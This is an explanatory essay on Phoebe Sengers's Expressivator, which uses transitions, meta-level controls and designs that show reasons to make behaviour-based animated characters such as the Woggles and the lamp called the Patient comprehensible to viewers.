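# Phoebe Sengers's Expressivator and the design of comprehensible agents

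## Why agents built from separate behaviours are hard to follow

The Expressivator is a programming framework for making animated characters comprehensible, so that people watching a character can tell what it is doing and why. Phoebe Sengers built it in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University, where she took a doctorate that combined computer science with literary and cultural theory. The fullest account is her thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (1998). In its title, she mocks the habit of explaining living things as tidy boxes with few connections between them. Two conference papers, *Do the Thing Right* (1998) and *Designing Comprehensible Agents* (1999), describe the system more briefly.

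Sengers worked in the Oz Project, a group that Joseph Bates led at Carnegie Mellon. Its members wanted people to take part in interactive stories, which required agents, programs that each represent a whole creature or person and act in a simulated world without human control. In *Believable Agents*, Loyall (1997) called such a character believable if it conveys a convincing personality and lets the audience suspend disbelief. Avoiding visible blunders matters far more for this than intelligence, which would spoil Loyall's example, the cartoon hunter Elmer Fudd. In *Integrating Reactivity, Goals, and Emotion in a Broad Agent*, Bates, Loyall and Reilly (1992) wanted users to be able to imagine that the simulated world was real without its behaviour disrupting that belief. They accepted shallow abilities as long as the character had many of them, but combining those abilities turned out to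 be the hard part.

### Behaviours, and how Hap runs them

Early AI researchers usually divided an agent by mental function. One group worked on vision, another on language and another on planning, and they put off joining the parts. The combined agent could be slow. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s and early 1970s, could take more than an hour to complete one cycle of sensing its surroundings, updating an internal model, deciding what to do and doing it.

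Behaviour-based AI, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks championed in the 1980s, divides an agent by activity. A behaviour is a named unit of the program that produces one recognisable activity, such as wandering, sleeping or following a wall, and contains all the sensing and acting that activity needs. The wall-following unit, for example, reads the sensors and turns the wheels itself, without a central planner, and has almost no information about the other units. A designer can therefore write and test behaviours one at a time, and a robot with only two of them is already a complete but simple agent. The program still needs a way to decide which behaviour controls the body, so Brooks stacked behaviours in layers and let the higher ones block the output of the lower ones.

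The Oz Project had its own language for this, Hap, which Loyall and Bates designed for writing characters. A goal in Hap is a name for something the character may be doing, such as amusing itself. A behaviour is a recipe for pursuing that goal, made up of physical movements and further goals, which have their own recipes. The author can write several recipes for one goal and attach a condition to each. For example, Lyotard, a simulated house cat that Bates and colleagues built, could seek attention by meowing or, in an aggressive mood, by nipping. Hap chooses among the author's recipes and does no planning of its own. It considers only the recipes whose conditions hold, prefers the more specific ones, and tries another if its choice fails. On every pass, it also drops goals that events have satisfied and recipes that no longer suit the situation.

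This makes a character quick to respond. In one run, the cat Lyotard was sitting on a chair licking himself when a person he disliked came into the room. His emotion model produced fear, which created a goal of avoiding harm, and he jumped down and ran.

A Hap character can also pursue several goals at once. The author gives each goal a priority, and Hap runs higher-priority goals first. The author can also mark two goals as conflicting so that Hap never runs them together. These methods determine which goals run, but not how the transition between them will look.

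### The Woggles

In 1992 thirteen people, including Sengers and other Oz members, used Hap to build *The Edge of Intention*, an animated world of small, sociable, emotional creatures called Woggles, which played with one another and with the user. The public first saw the Woggles that year at the AI-based art exhibition of AAAI-92, an American AI conference. Loyall and Bates described the technical side in *Real-time Control of Animated Broad Agents* (1993).

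The team first wrote the activities separately: sleeping, dancing, moping, fighting, playing follow-the-leader. These were fairly easy to write, and Sengers recalls that each was a pleasure to watch on its own. Combining them in one creature, she says, was a nightmare. Woggles fought while they were asleep. A Woggle startled out of sleep would go through its next few activities with its eyes shut, because sleeping had closed them and no later behaviour was written to open them. Some Woggles switched between activities too fast for anyone to tell what they were doing, while others continued an activity long after events had made it inappropriate, and so looked clueless. Still others alternated between two behaviours until their surroundings changed drastically.

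With a deadline near, the team patched the system by limiting each Woggle to one high-level behaviour at a time and resetting the most conspicuous parts of its body at each switch, so that its eyes opened, its trembling stopped and it stood up straight. The designers then expressed personality by making some Woggles more likely than others to take up a given activity when it was appropriate. These changes clearly helped, but Sengers reports that all the old faults still appeared regularly. A reset would be a weak remedy because a sleeping Woggle that snaps upright with its eyes open looks like a machine changing modes, even though it no longer looks broken.

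Loyall believed instead that many of the faults came from a bug in the way Hap handled conflicts between goals. Sengers reports this in a footnote and grants that it may be part of the explanation. But she answers that substantial problems remained when other designers used a corrected version, citing Scott Neal Reilly's later characters and her own. The two explanations probably cover different faults. A bug in conflict handling would account very well for fighting while asleep, since a conflict mark should rule out that pairing. It would explain much less about the closed eyes, because those behaviours ran one after the other and never conflicted. Sengers's reply is also limited, because it relies on designers' experience with different characters rather than a comparison of the same Woggles before and after the repair.

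Sengers's better evidence that the trouble goes beyond one program comes from systems that arbitrated between behaviours in other ways but had related faults. Brooks wrote that getting a robot to integrate more than a dozen behaviours was still a challenge for the field. Philip Agre and David Chapman, who built the video-game player Pengi, admitted that it "regularly does silly things" in situations they had not prepared it for. Silas, an animated dog by Bruce Blumberg, performed each of its behaviours clearly, but Sengers judged that this made its leaps between them more jarring. These are one researcher's readings of demonstrations and reports, and she says that one of the systems, Pattie Maes's, is difficult to judge accurately without seeing it run. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to need explaining.

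### Why the joins show

Agents built from separate behaviours commonly act incoherently. They switch abruptly from one behaviour to another, or they mix actions from several behaviours into a senseless jumble. Sengers calls this "schizophrenia", a metaphor she takes from psychiatry and cultural theory. Critics had argued that psychiatric institutions made patients incomprehensible by reducing them to lists of symptoms, and she chose the word to draw a parallel with designers, who reduce agents to lists of behaviours. She adds that the illness is serious and that she does not mean to make light of it.

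Before writing any code, a designer who wants to build an artificial dog watches dogs, or imagines one, and sorts what the dog does under headings such as eat, sleep and play fetch. The headings then become modules. Sengers calls this step atomization, and she stresses that the headings are an interpretation. A living dog falls asleep gradually, and many of its movements fit no heading. The artificial dog can move only when a module makes it move, so every movement belongs to a behaviour on the designer's list, and every behaviour stops at a definite instant. Because the designer chose headings that are easy to recognise, viewers recognise the behaviours too, and notice where one ends and the next begins.

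Sengers (2004) argues in *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* that designers write behaviours in isolation and the program interleaves them as opportunities arise, but users interpret what they see in sequence and look for the relation between one behaviour and the next. If the program contains no such relation, users can't find one. This explains the confusion more convincingly than abruptness alone, because animals also sometimes switch abruptly. A user who had seen the disliked visitor come in would not be puzzled by Lyotard's leap from the chair.

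Sengers thinks the two obvious solutions both fail. The first is to do without high-level behaviours as blocks and let the program choose single actions moment by moment, roughly as Pengi does. This removes the sharp breaks, but each action still makes sense only as part of the activity for which the designer wrote it, so mixing actions from several activities easily produces nonsense. The second, which Loyall advised, is to give up separate modules and write all the parts of the character together. Loyall warns in his thesis of "the hazards of modularity" and says a believable agent must avoid visible boundaries between its capabilities. Sengers agrees that these boundaries are a problem, but thinks his solution is impractical for a large character, because nobody can understand or debug a program in which every behaviour depends on every other. She cites the Woggles as the experience that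 taught her this.

Sengers says designers face a catch-22, because modules cause the incoherence but nobody can write a complex agent without them. She says no clever new algorithm will solve the problem.

This argument depends on two premises. The first is that people cannot keep track of a large program unless they divide it up. This is hard to dispute for code that people write by hand, and Sengers limits her case to agents built mostly that way. She allows that a machine might learn deeply interrelated behaviour automatically, though she suspects it would also have to learn in modules. The second premise is that divisions in the code must appear as divisions in what the audience sees. This is much weaker, and Sengers's own solution depends on denying it. The premise holds only if the designer divides the program exactly where observers expect one activity to end and another to begin.

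Incoherence does not matter for every agent. A robot vacuum cleaner that switches abruptly from vacuuming to wandering around the house still cleans just as well. But incoherence ruins a character in a story, and it can be a practical nuisance in a tool. Someone who steers a partly autonomous robot from a distance has to see quickly what it is doing, and constant unexplained switching makes that difficult.

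### From choosing the action to expressing it

Most behaviour-based researchers treated the coordination of behaviours as a problem of action-selection, which means choosing at each moment the action that best serves the agent's goals. Maes (1989) described an influential approach in *How to Do the Right Thing*. Her agent is a collection of "competence modules", each able to do one thing, and links between the modules record which actions enable or interfere with others. A module gains energy if the current situation allows its action or if the action serves a goal. Energy spreads along the enabling links, and the interfering links reduce it. This process selects a module without a central controller, and on average it selects the one most likely to advance the most important goal.

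Even if such a scheme always chose the most useful action, an observer could still be confused, because the energies that explain the choice are inside the program and the screen shows only a creature dropping one activity for another. Sengers therefore reversed Maes's phrase. *Do the Thing Right* is about action-expression, which means choosing, at each moment, the action that best communicates the goals, activities and emotions that the designer intends. She credits the term to Tom Porter of the animation studio Pixar. She found even action-expression too narrow, because it still focuses on which action to choose. In her view, how an agent carries out an activity matters to an audience at least as much as whether the activity was the best available.

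Researchers commonly defined agents by their autonomy, meaning their independence of the people who make and use them. Sengers does not deny that this notion is useful, but she thinks it hides how much both groups contribute. Someone who builds an artificial cat has ideas about what the cat does and why, and wants viewers to pick up those ideas. Sengers therefore treats the agent as a communication between a designer and an audience, made through the program. She acknowledges that other researchers on believable agents were already moving this way, but adds that the idea applies outside entertainment, wherever people have to understand a machine in order to work with it, as with office robots and automated flight systems. *Designing Comprehensible Agents* therefore makes comprehensibility a concern from the start of the design, in contrast to systems that add explanations afterwards.

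Seen like this, the catch-22 loosens. The designer needs modules, and the designer reads the code. The audience needs coherence, and the audience never sees the code. Sengers draws one rule from each half:

- **Remember the designer.** Keep the program modular, so that the person writing it can understand and control it.
- **Remember the audience.** Integrate the impression that the behaviours make, and leave the behaviours themselves separate.

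The rule about the audience is the unusual one, because it allows a program to stay in separate pieces as long as observers can't see where one ends and the next begins. Sengers hides these breaks mainly with transitions, behaviours that connect two others, so that the break in the code falls in the middle of what the observer sees as a single activity. The rule also makes the designer responsible for how the audience interprets the agent. A behaviour that runs perfectly as code still fails if the audience takes it for something else.

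## Joining behaviours with transitions and meta-level controls

An agent whose behaviours stay separate in the code still needs a way to move from one to the next without confusing observers. Sengers proposed transitions for this in *Do the Thing Right*.

In the thesis, Sengers explains the idea with an imaginary guard dog that has four behaviours: eating, sleeping, chewing a bone and barking at intruders. A burglar appears and the dog barks. Meanwhile, a counter representing tiredness rises in the program until sleeping outranks barking. The dog stops at once and passes out on the floor. This is a defensible choice for a tired dog, but someone watching can't see the counter and might think that the dog had died or that the burglar had drugged it.

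A transition from barking to sleeping would take over shortly before that point. It ends the barking behaviour but keeps the dog barking while gradually making it look sleepy. The dog droops, barks more slowly, lies down, barks a few more times, yawns and falls asleep. The program now switches twice, into the transition and out of it, but viewers will probably miss both switches because the dog is still barking after the first and already dozing off at the second.

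### Why averaging movements is not enough

Sengers borrowed from several researchers who had already found ways to smooth an agent's movements. Ken Perlin built an animated dancer whose behaviours set the angles of its joints. When the dancer changed from a rumba to a walk, the weight of the rumba fell gradually from 1 to 0 while the weight of the walk rose from 0 to 1, and the program multiplied each behaviour's movements by its weight. If the rumba set the knee bend at 30 degrees and the walk set it at 10, the knee would bend 20 degrees halfway through the change.

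Luc Steels ran all of a robot's behaviours at once and added their commands together. If one behaviour steers left around a wall and another steers right, the sum can send the robot straight into the wall. Blumberg's dog Silas returned to standing between actions. This prevented impossible changes of posture, but Silas also stood up between lying down and sitting, which Blumberg agreed did not look quite right.

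Sengers thought that James Lester and his colleague Stone had the most developed system. Their character, Herman the Bug, taught children through hand-made animation clips. If one clip ended on the same frame that the next began on, the program joined them directly. Otherwise, it played a short linking clip between them. Herman also linked topics verbally, and sat up before an explanation so that the children knew to pay attention.

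Apart from Herman's links and warnings, these methods work on postures and movements. Two knee angles can be averaged, but larger activities often can't. Sengers points out that there is no average of going to the store and staying at home.

### Ways of joining two behaviours

Sengers therefore drew up a list of transition types, partly from existing systems and partly by brainstorming, as she admits. She gives the total as 12, but the list has 13 entries. She tried many of them on the Patient, a lamp she animated as an inmate of a virtual junkyard, where a machine called the Overseer watches and punishes it.

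Three of the transition types run both behaviours at once. In a parallel blend, the two use different parts of the body, as in walking and talking. An average blend would combine their movement commands, much as Perlin did. Sengers found this nearly impossible to build in Hap, and she could think of few cases where averaging muscle commands, such as those for eating and sleeping, would mean anything. In a virtual blend, one behaviour goes on sensing the world and affecting the agent's emotions but can't move the body. Sengers used this when the Overseer knocked the Patient, a lamp, unconscious, so that the lamp's fear could still change while it lay on the ground. She had a lot of trouble getting this to work. The unconscious lamp moved around because some movements escaped the block, and it leapt back into its old activity the moment the block ended.

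Partway through the list, Sengers noticed that she had slipped back into thinking about the program. Observers need only the impression that two behaviours are mixing, and a piece of one behaviour may be enough to give it. Four types work in this way:

- A subroutine blend adds a characteristic part of one behaviour to the other. The Patient can look around the junkyard and still glance at the Overseer now and then.
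- A principled subroutine blend builds a new behaviour from parts of both. This worked well when the Patient climbed out of the machine that examines it and began to explore, but it was almost as much work as writing a whole new behaviour.
- A symbolic reduction cuts one behaviour down to a gesture, such as a look or a tic, and inserts it into the other.
- A reductive blend turns one behaviour into a quality of the other. Moping becomes slowness, for example, and hiding becomes fear.

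The guard dog's transition is what Sengers calls an explanatory changeover. The agent finishes the old activity, does something that shows why it is changing, and then begins the new one. She used this type for most of the Patient's transitions and found it easy to write. However, an agent responds more slowly while it is explaining itself. The Patient could be so busy showing that it was about to read a notice that it failed to react to an attack. She dealt with this by keeping explanations short and letting urgent transitions override others. In an accidental transition, the agent checks whether what it has just done looks like the start of some sensible activity, and if so continues with that activity. Sengers based this type on her cat, who would fall off a windowsill and then act as if he had meant to.

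Sometimes an abrupt change is correct. A sudden break has no joining movement, and Sengers found it very effective when the Patient whirled around to face the approaching Overseer, because the Patient seemed immediately frightened. The same jump makes other agents confusing, but here it has a visible cause. An interruption suspends one behaviour for another and then returns to the first. This works for a sigh, but not for a long spell of unconsciousness, because the Patient would wake and stare at the same piece of rubbish as before.

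The last two types are for special circumstances. An off-screen transition skips straight to the new behaviour if the user is looking elsewhere, and Sengers built this into the system as normal practice. An unknown transition fills a lull by having the agent look around. She wrote one for the Patient but never used it, because the activity had no reason for her to show.

### Seven ways for one behaviour to affect another

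Most of these transitions are impossible if behaviours cannot detect or affect one another. To replace barking with sleeping, a transition has to detect that barking is running, stop it and start the sleeping behaviour. This reduces the independence that lets designers write behaviours one at a time, so Sengers looked for the smallest set of exceptions that would support her transition types. She arrived at seven meta-level controls, her term for operations that let one behaviour inspect or change another.

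1. **Query other behaviours.** A behaviour can check which others are running or have run recently. It then depends on those behaviours by name, so a change to one may require a change to the other. In return, a transition can start at the right moment. Hap already kept the necessary records as a side effect of its design, though few of its users knew this.
2. **Delete a behaviour.** Code outside a behaviour can now end it, whatever the behaviour's own conditions say. This prevents old activities from returning after they have lost their point. Ordinary Hap leaves a displaced behaviour dormant and later resumes it, with nothing to tell the behaviour that time has passed.
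3. **Add a behaviour at the top level.** Normally a behaviour can start only sub-behaviours of its own, and in Hap it must stay active until they finish. A transition that started exercising in this way would last as long as the exercise. With this control it can change what the whole agent is doing and then end.
4. **Add a sub-behaviour to another behaviour.** The second behaviour now includes something that its own code does not contain. The designer can carry over a reaction from the previous activity without writing a special version of the new one.
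5. **Change the variables that colour a behaviour.** Several behaviours read shared values such as fear, so one can alter how another looks. The Patient's fear determines how near the Overseer must come before the lamp trembles. Without such variables, the Patient might go from miserable moping straight into a cheerful hop.
6. **Block a behaviour's movements.** One behaviour can take away another's control of the body without stopping its sensing or its emotional effects. Each movement command first checks whether the behaviour's "muscles" are on. This makes the virtual blend possible.
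7. **Move a running sub-behaviour.** One behaviour can lose part of itself to another while both are active. In principle this lets an activity continue without a restart, but it also disturbs the structure of both behaviours.

The seventh control was the hardest to build, and Sengers compares it to brain surgery on the agent. She never used it, because she could get the same effect by deleting the sub-behaviour and starting a new copy elsewhere, so the Patient needed fewer than seven controls.

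Deleting behaviours during a transition is complicated because what observers have recognised lags behind what the program is doing. Suppose the Patient has just changed from looking around fearfully to looking around curiously, and the Overseer approaches before any curiosity is visible. According to the Expressivator's record of what has probably reached the observer, which Sengers calls sign management, the Patient is still looking around fearfully. The transition should therefore start from fear. But if it deletes only the fearful behaviour, which has already ended, the curious one will continue and the Patient will tremble and explore at the same time. Sengers solved this by having each transition delete every competing behaviour at its level.

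The controls also help the designer more generally. In plain Hap, a change of activity results from a combination of conditions, priorities and conflicts, and the reason for it isn't written in any one part of the program. A transition puts the change in one place, where the designer can attach a visible reaction to it. When Sengers wrote the Overseer in plain Hap, its activities were simple, but she spent many days trying to make each one run at the right time. After long interruptions it would head back to whatever spot it had last been patrolling towards, and she finally gave up and borrowed the deletion control. This is one programmer's experience, but the deletion control clearly addresses the specific fault she found.

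The slide *Expressivator (P.Sengers)* describes reduced modularity as the drawback of aiming for quality rather than correctness, which seems fair. A designer who deletes or rewrites a behaviour has to check every transition that refers to it, although the designer can at least find most of these references in the transitions. *Principled generation of expressive behavior in an interactive exhibit* (Petta, 1999) draws on the Expressivator for work on another animated character.

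### From reading to exercising

One change in the Patient's routine uses most of the controls. The lamp is reading a schedule of daily activities on the junkyard fence at a time when it should be exercising, and the Overseer approaches menacingly. Without a transition, the Patient starts to exercise the instant it senses the Overseer. Sengers wrote the following sequence instead:

| Step | What happens | Control used |
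|---|---|---|
| Start | Reading is active and the Overseer has approached | Query |
| 1 | The reading behaviour ends | Delete |
| 2 | The Patient looks at the Overseer | None |
| 3 | It looks at the schedule | None |
| 4 | It shows sudden shock | None |
| 5 | It looks at the Overseer again | None |
| 6 | It does some quick, sloppy exercises | None |
| 7 | The full exercise behaviour starts, with high energy | Add at top level; change a variable |
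| 8 | Exercise gains a part that watches the Overseer | Add a sub-behaviour |
| 9 | The energy falls gradually as the Overseer leaves | Change a variable |

The code breaks between behaviours in unexpected places. The reading behaviour has ended by step 1, but the Patient looks at the schedule again in step 3. It starts to exercise in step 6, before the exercise behaviour exists. When that behaviour takes over in step 7, the Patient is already moving in the right way, so the switch happens in the middle of an activity, as with the barking dog.

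The sequence also combines several transition types. The looks and the shock explain the change, the looks at the Overseer reduce the fright of discovery to a gesture, and the fading energy gives the exercise a panicky quality that wears off. The boundaries between types are loose, and Sengers calls the fading energy a reductive blend in one chapter and a symbolic reduction in an appendix. More importantly, the exercise behaviour itself remains simple. She did not need to write a separate panicked version, because the transition supplies the energy and the watching.

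### How many transitions a designer has to write

The obvious objection to transitions is the amount of work they could require. Going from barking to sleeping looks different from going from sleeping to barking, so each ordered pair of behaviours could need its own transition. With n behaviours, there are n(n − 1) such pairs. The Patient has 24 behaviours that observers should recognise, which Sengers calls signifiers, so she would have had to write 552 transitions if every pair needed one.

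Sengers wrote 40 transitions. Much of the reduction comes from organising behaviours on two levels. Eight of the Patient's signifiers are high-level activities, such as exercising or moping by the fence, and the rest are smaller activities within them, such as sighing. Transitions need to connect the high-level signifiers with one another, but low-level signifiers only with others in the same group. Sengers calculates that this leaves at most 64 transitions between high-level signifiers and 82 between low-level ones. The first figure is slightly too high because it includes pairing each of the eight with itself.

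Grouping avoids more transitions as an agent gains activities. If a character had 100 small activities, connecting every pair would take 9,900 transitions. In ten groups of ten, the same activities would need at most 900 transitions within the groups and another 90 between them. If n activities are always divided into about √n equal groups, the total grows roughly in proportion to n√n rather than n².

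The rest of the reduction, from 146 possible transitions to 15 between high-level signifiers and 25 between low-level ones, depended on the particular character. Many changes of behaviour made no sense. For instance, nothing follows the Patient's death, and its lifeless, mechanical movements at the start of the story always give way to fear of the Overseer. Some transitions could lead into a given behaviour from any other, and an interruption handled both the switch into a behaviour and the return from it. Sengers also wrote general transitions and adjusted them where they looked wrong. One transition out of sighing worked almost everywhere, but quick glances around looked odd straight after such a slow movement, so she added one slow look in between.

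These numbers make the method look practical for a character of the Patient's size, but they are weaker evidence for a character whose activities can follow one another in any order, because the Patient's story rules out many combinations. A more elaborate design, which Sengers did not finish building, had 27 transitions between high-level signifiers, still under half of those possible by her count. But a pair of behaviours can need more than one transition if the agent can switch between them for different reasons, and she mostly gave the Patient only one reason for each change.

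### Smooth changes that explained nothing

The first transitions worked as Sengers had designed them. They made the breaks between behaviours much harder to see, and the Patient's movements flowed into one another, but the Patient was no easier to understand.

Sengers describes a change from watching the Overseer to glancing curiously around the junkyard. The transition mixed the two kinds of glance, with fewer and fewer at the Overseer, until the Patient was looking only at the junkyard. It was impossible to tell where one behaviour ended and the other began, or why the Patient was looking at these things in this order. Its choices seemed arbitrary, and she concedes that they more or less were. The agent had gone from "randomly jumping between behaviors to randomly morphing between behaviors."

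Sengers reached this verdict by watching the Patient herself, without a user study. She had written the code and wanted the method to succeed, so if even she could not see a reason for the glances, other viewers were unlikely to. Another transition, from looking around fearfully to looking around curiously, had a similar fault. Sengers first lowered the Patient's fear and then switched behaviours. The join was so smooth that viewers could not tell that the activity had changed, or why the lamp had become less afraid.

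The guard dog's transition is smooth and still makes sense, because the drooping and yawning show that the dog is tired, which is why it stops barking. The Patient's alternating glances showed no such reason. Sengers decided that she had been treating her audience as passive viewers who only needed the program's seams hidden from them, and she redesigned her transitions to show why the agent was changing its behaviour.

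## Showing why an agent changes its behaviour, and judging the result

Sengers found a model for the redesign in character animation. In 1986 Pixar released *Luxo, Jr.*, a short computer-animated film by John Lasseter about two lamps and a ball. The small lamp, Junior, plays with the ball until it bursts, looks disappointed and soon finds a bigger one, while the large lamp, Senior, watches. Neither lamp speaks, but the audience can easily follow what they feel and want. Sengers treated the film as if a behaviour-based program had generated it. She listed each lamp's behaviours and studied what happened between one behaviour and the next.

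The lamps sometimes blended one activity into the next, as the Patient had done. After sighing over the burst ball, Junior moves off with sad, sighing hops. More often, the lamps stopped, showed what they were about to do, and then did it. Junior, for example, looks at the ball and hunkers down before jumping on it. Animators call this anticipation, and Lasseter wrote that it may tell the audience what a character will do without telling them why. Sengers found that other devices conveyed the reasons. A shock reaction shows that something unexpected has happened. Often the old and new activities involve the same object, so the change looks like a response to that object. Sometimes the other lamp's behaviour explains the change, as when Senior reacts with shock to something off screen and the big ball then rolls in.

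Sengers also asked a professional animator, Steve Curcuru, to analyse the film independently. He knew nothing about behaviour-based AI at the time and paid more attention to the form of the movements. For example, a quick movement after a slow one suggests a new thought. In a typical transition, he said, the lamp does something, holds still, and then does something different. The audience assumes that the lamp was thinking during the pause and that whatever it was looking at changed its mind. Sengers concluded that transitions make a character seem to act reflectively rather than by reflex.

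This is an informal study of one very successful film, and Sengers says her way of dividing it into behaviours is only one reasonable way. Some of the film does not fit the division. Senior's watching, for example, is both an activity and a way of filling the time between activities. An animator also knows the whole plot in advance, but the designer of an interactive character does not. Still, Sengers and Curcuru came from different fields, and both found that the joins in the film were there to communicate something.

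### Why observers look for reasons

To explain why this works, Sengers drew on narrative psychology, which the psychologist Jerome Bruner developed. In this account, people understand a toaster through cause and effect, but they understand a person by fitting their actions into a story. In the thesis, Sengers gives a two-sentence story: a man sees that the light is out, and he kills himself. The story makes no sense until the listener learns that the man kept a lighthouse and that a ship ran aground during the night.

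People also look for connections between events over time. If Fred has an argument and then kicks the cat, they assume that he kicked it because of the argument. When a designer has written an agent's behaviours separately, people often can't find such a connection between them.

One possible remedy is to show observers what the program is doing. Sengers calls the belief behind this the Agent Transparency Assumption. Blumberg, for example, wanted observers to understand which goal the system was working on, how it assessed its progress and what it would probably do next. Sengers answers that designers see those goals in an agent because they put them there, while everyone else sees only its movements and builds an explanation from them. When two spheres with eyeballs flatten themselves and move towards each other, people often say that a fight is starting, whether or not the code contains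 one. Asking people to see the agent as its code therefore wastes their existing skill at explaining what they see. Sengers wants designers to learn to see the agent as its audience does.

Sengers is right that observers work from movements, but this is a weaker criticism of Blumberg than it seems, because knowing an agent's goal and likely next action is a large part of understanding it. The real disagreement is over whether observers should learn the goals in the code or the goals the designer wants them to see, which can differ.

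Bruner's theory gives a reason to expect that people will look for a story, but no reason to expect that a particular glance or startled movement will lead them to the right one. Sengers presents her application of his ideas to AI as an interpretation.

### Transitions with reasons

In the redesigned system, behaviours "should be as simple as possible." Observers miss most of the subtle variation that programmers enjoy writing, so Sengers put her effort into the connections between behaviours.

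Each transition now has two parts, a trigger and a demon. The trigger runs in the background, checking which behaviours are active and what is happening nearby. When its conditions hold, it records which behaviour should end, which should begin and a label for the reason, such as "afraid_of_overseer". The demon, code that waits for a particular event, responds to this record by playing a sequence that shows the reason. This division lets the same reason look different in different situations. When the Overseer frightens the Patient, the lamp normally whirls round to face it and cowers. If the Patient's light is out, it cannot see, so it whirls about as if trying to find the Overseer.

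To design an activity, Sengers first lists the smaller behaviours that make it up. She then writes down every reason for going from one to another and how the Patient will show it. Her plan for moping by the fence has four transitions:

| From | To | Reason | What observers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking out | Sighing | The Patient wishes it were out there | It stops looking for a moment, lost in reverie |
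| Looking out | Walking along the fence | It is bored with this spot | It looks at the place it will walk to, then goes there |
| Sighing | Looking out | It is sad but still wants to look | It resumes after the interruption |
| Walking along the fence | Looking out | It can now see what it wanted to see | It turns and looks intently |

Sengers repeats the procedure for changes between whole activities, such as from moping to headbanging. A slide from the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) describes transitions as connecting only high-level activities, but most of the Patient's transitions connected smaller behaviours.

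In following the procedure, Sengers often found that she wanted the Patient to change behaviour but had no idea why it should. She also had to change how its fear worked. At first, fear rose whenever the Overseer was near, even if the Patient had shown no reaction, so its later trembling seemed to have no cause. In the new version, fear rises when the Patient visibly reacts. Sengers admits that this is psychologically dubious, because the fearful behaviour now causes the fear, but observers can see where the fear came from.

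The behaviours had to change too. For the Woggles, Sengers had written a version of follow-the-leader with three behaviours running at once. One copied the leader's jumps, another copied its squashes, and the third caught up if the Woggle fell behind. It worked well, but all three did some of the watching, usually without moving the Woggle's eyes. Her redesign on paper has separate behaviours for watching, copying and catching up, because those are what an observer should notice. The follower strains to see a distant leader before hurrying after it, and pants when it arrives.

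### The Patient's death

The clearest comparison in the thesis uses the end of *The Industrial Graveyard*, the interactive story in which the Patient appears. The user plays an auditor who can move the camera and order the Overseer to harass the Patient, but can do nothing to help it. Near the end, the Patient's light fails and it beats its head on the ground to fix a short circuit. The Overseer decides that the Patient is no longer worth monitoring and comes to destroy it.

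Without transitions, the Patient stops beating its head the instant the Overseer approaches. It cowers and trembles while a machine comes down over it and kills it. The reaction is reasonable, but the Patient has cowered through most of the story, so nothing marks this occasion as different. One user thought the machine was for taking X-rays.

Sengers designed the other version with help from Michael Mateas, a colleague in the Oz Project. The Patient crouches and whirls around blindly. As the machine arrives, the Patient turns towards the camera and its light comes on. It looks up slowly at the machine, trembles, and turns quickly back to the user. It repeats this once in case the user missed it, then keeps looking at the user until it dies.

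Sengers reports that the people she showed this to could understand the first version, but that the second gave them a better grasp of what was happening and made them pity the Patient much more. The glances probably explain the danger, since they direct attention to the machine. It is less clear that the explanation caused the pity, because a character that stares at the user while it dies would be upsetting even if the user had already understood everything.

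### Explanations added afterwards

In *Designing Comprehensible Agents*, Sengers says that explanation systems added to finished agents have often been disappointing. Her thesis gives the example of expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's reasoning. Some reached correct conclusions through obscure reasoning, and people were reluctant to trust them. Their designers then tried to add explanations, mostly without success.

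Sengers argues that comprehensibility depends on how the program is organised, so small changes at the end come too late. In a behaviour-based agent, for example, an explanation system added later would have to reconstruct why the program changed behaviours, whereas a transition trigger records the reason when the change happens.

Sengers presents the Expressivator as four technical innovations. The design starts with signs and signifiers. A sign is a label that the agent stores after making a movement that observers should interpret in a particular way. The other three innovations in her 2004 essay are sign management, transitions and meta-level controls. She calls transitions the keystone because they bring the other parts together.

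Her evidence against added explanations is thin, consisting of her experience with one system and a general remark about expert systems. She did not build an explanation system for the Patient and compare the two approaches. Her argument is also strongest for agents with visible bodies. Sengers concedes that the Expressivator probably does not suit programs such as theorem provers, which reason in complex and abstract ways. Such a program has no posture or gaze to show its reasons, so a written explanation may be the best option, even if someone adds it late.

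### The study that never took place

James Lester, the researcher behind Herman the Bug, helped Sengers design a user study, but she writes in her acknowledgements that it "unfortunately never came into being." The evidence therefore consists of one character, her own comparisons of its behaviour with and without transitions, and the reactions of people who saw demonstrations. She says these reactions suggest that the Patient seems more alive with transitions, but that nobody has tested the system rigorously enough to be sure. At the end of her evaluation, she calls it an "as yet untested hope" that such agents will be easier to understand.

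The firmest measurements are of speed. The Patient's mind took about 14 milliseconds per frame and the graphics about 77, so the mind took some 15 per cent of their combined time. When the Patient changed behaviour, deleting the old behaviours added perhaps another 100 milliseconds, enough to cause a noticeable delay. These figures show that the system could run live on a 1990s workstation, but they don't measure whether anyone understood the Patient.

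Poor animation makes even the informal evidence hard to interpret. Sengers made a good-looking version of the headbanging in about five minutes in an animation editor, where she could set the lamp's position at every moment. The same movement took days in Hap. Hap sends commands such as "jump" to a separate motor system, which works out the movement, so the designer cannot control the exact timing. Sometimes the headbanging looked like nodding or a seizure. A user who misunderstood the Patient might therefore have been confused by the movement rather than by the missing reason.

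Sengers also doubts that statistical tests are the right way to judge such an agent. Some designers would prefer a character that changes how a few people think and live, even if most find it incomprehensible, to one that affects everyone slightly. Similarly, a novelist might not judge a book by the best-seller lists. This is a fair point about the value of art, but Sengers also claims that her method makes agents easier to understand. That claim is about how many people can tell what an agent is doing and why, so counting them is a sensible way to test it, even if the count misses what the character means to a devoted viewer.

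Sengers proposed testing transitions by showing some users the Patient with them and others the Patient without them. Each user would say aloud, on video, what the Patient was doing and why, and the researcher would compare the answers with what the designer had meant at each step. Sengers says the comparison would be subjective but not arbitrary, and she suggests adding a questionnaire about the Patient's personality for anyone who wants numbers. The experiment would have needed little new software, because the system already had a setting that turned transitions off.

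Comparing the Patient with and without transitions would not be enough, though, because transitions also clear leftover movements and postures between activities. In the version without them, Sengers had to add code to stop the trembling before each new behaviour, and other postures still carried over. Users might therefore do better with transitions only because the Patient made fewer obvious mistakes. A fairer test would add a third version, much like Sengers's first attempt, that clears the leftovers and smooths the movements but doesn't show why the behaviour changes. If showing the reasons matters, people should explain the Patient's changes better in her final version than in this third one.

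### When the visible reason is not the real one

An agent can appear to have a purpose that plays no part in how its program works. Before it dies, the Patient seems to search for the Overseer, but the code contains no search. The trigger checks that the story has reached its last stage, that the user has probably noticed the headbanging and that the Overseer is close. The demon then makes the Patient whirl around, wait 0.8 seconds, whirl around again and wait again before the death behaviour starts. Sengers acknowledges that the agent does not reason with the labels on its transitions, which are there to remind the designer what to show.

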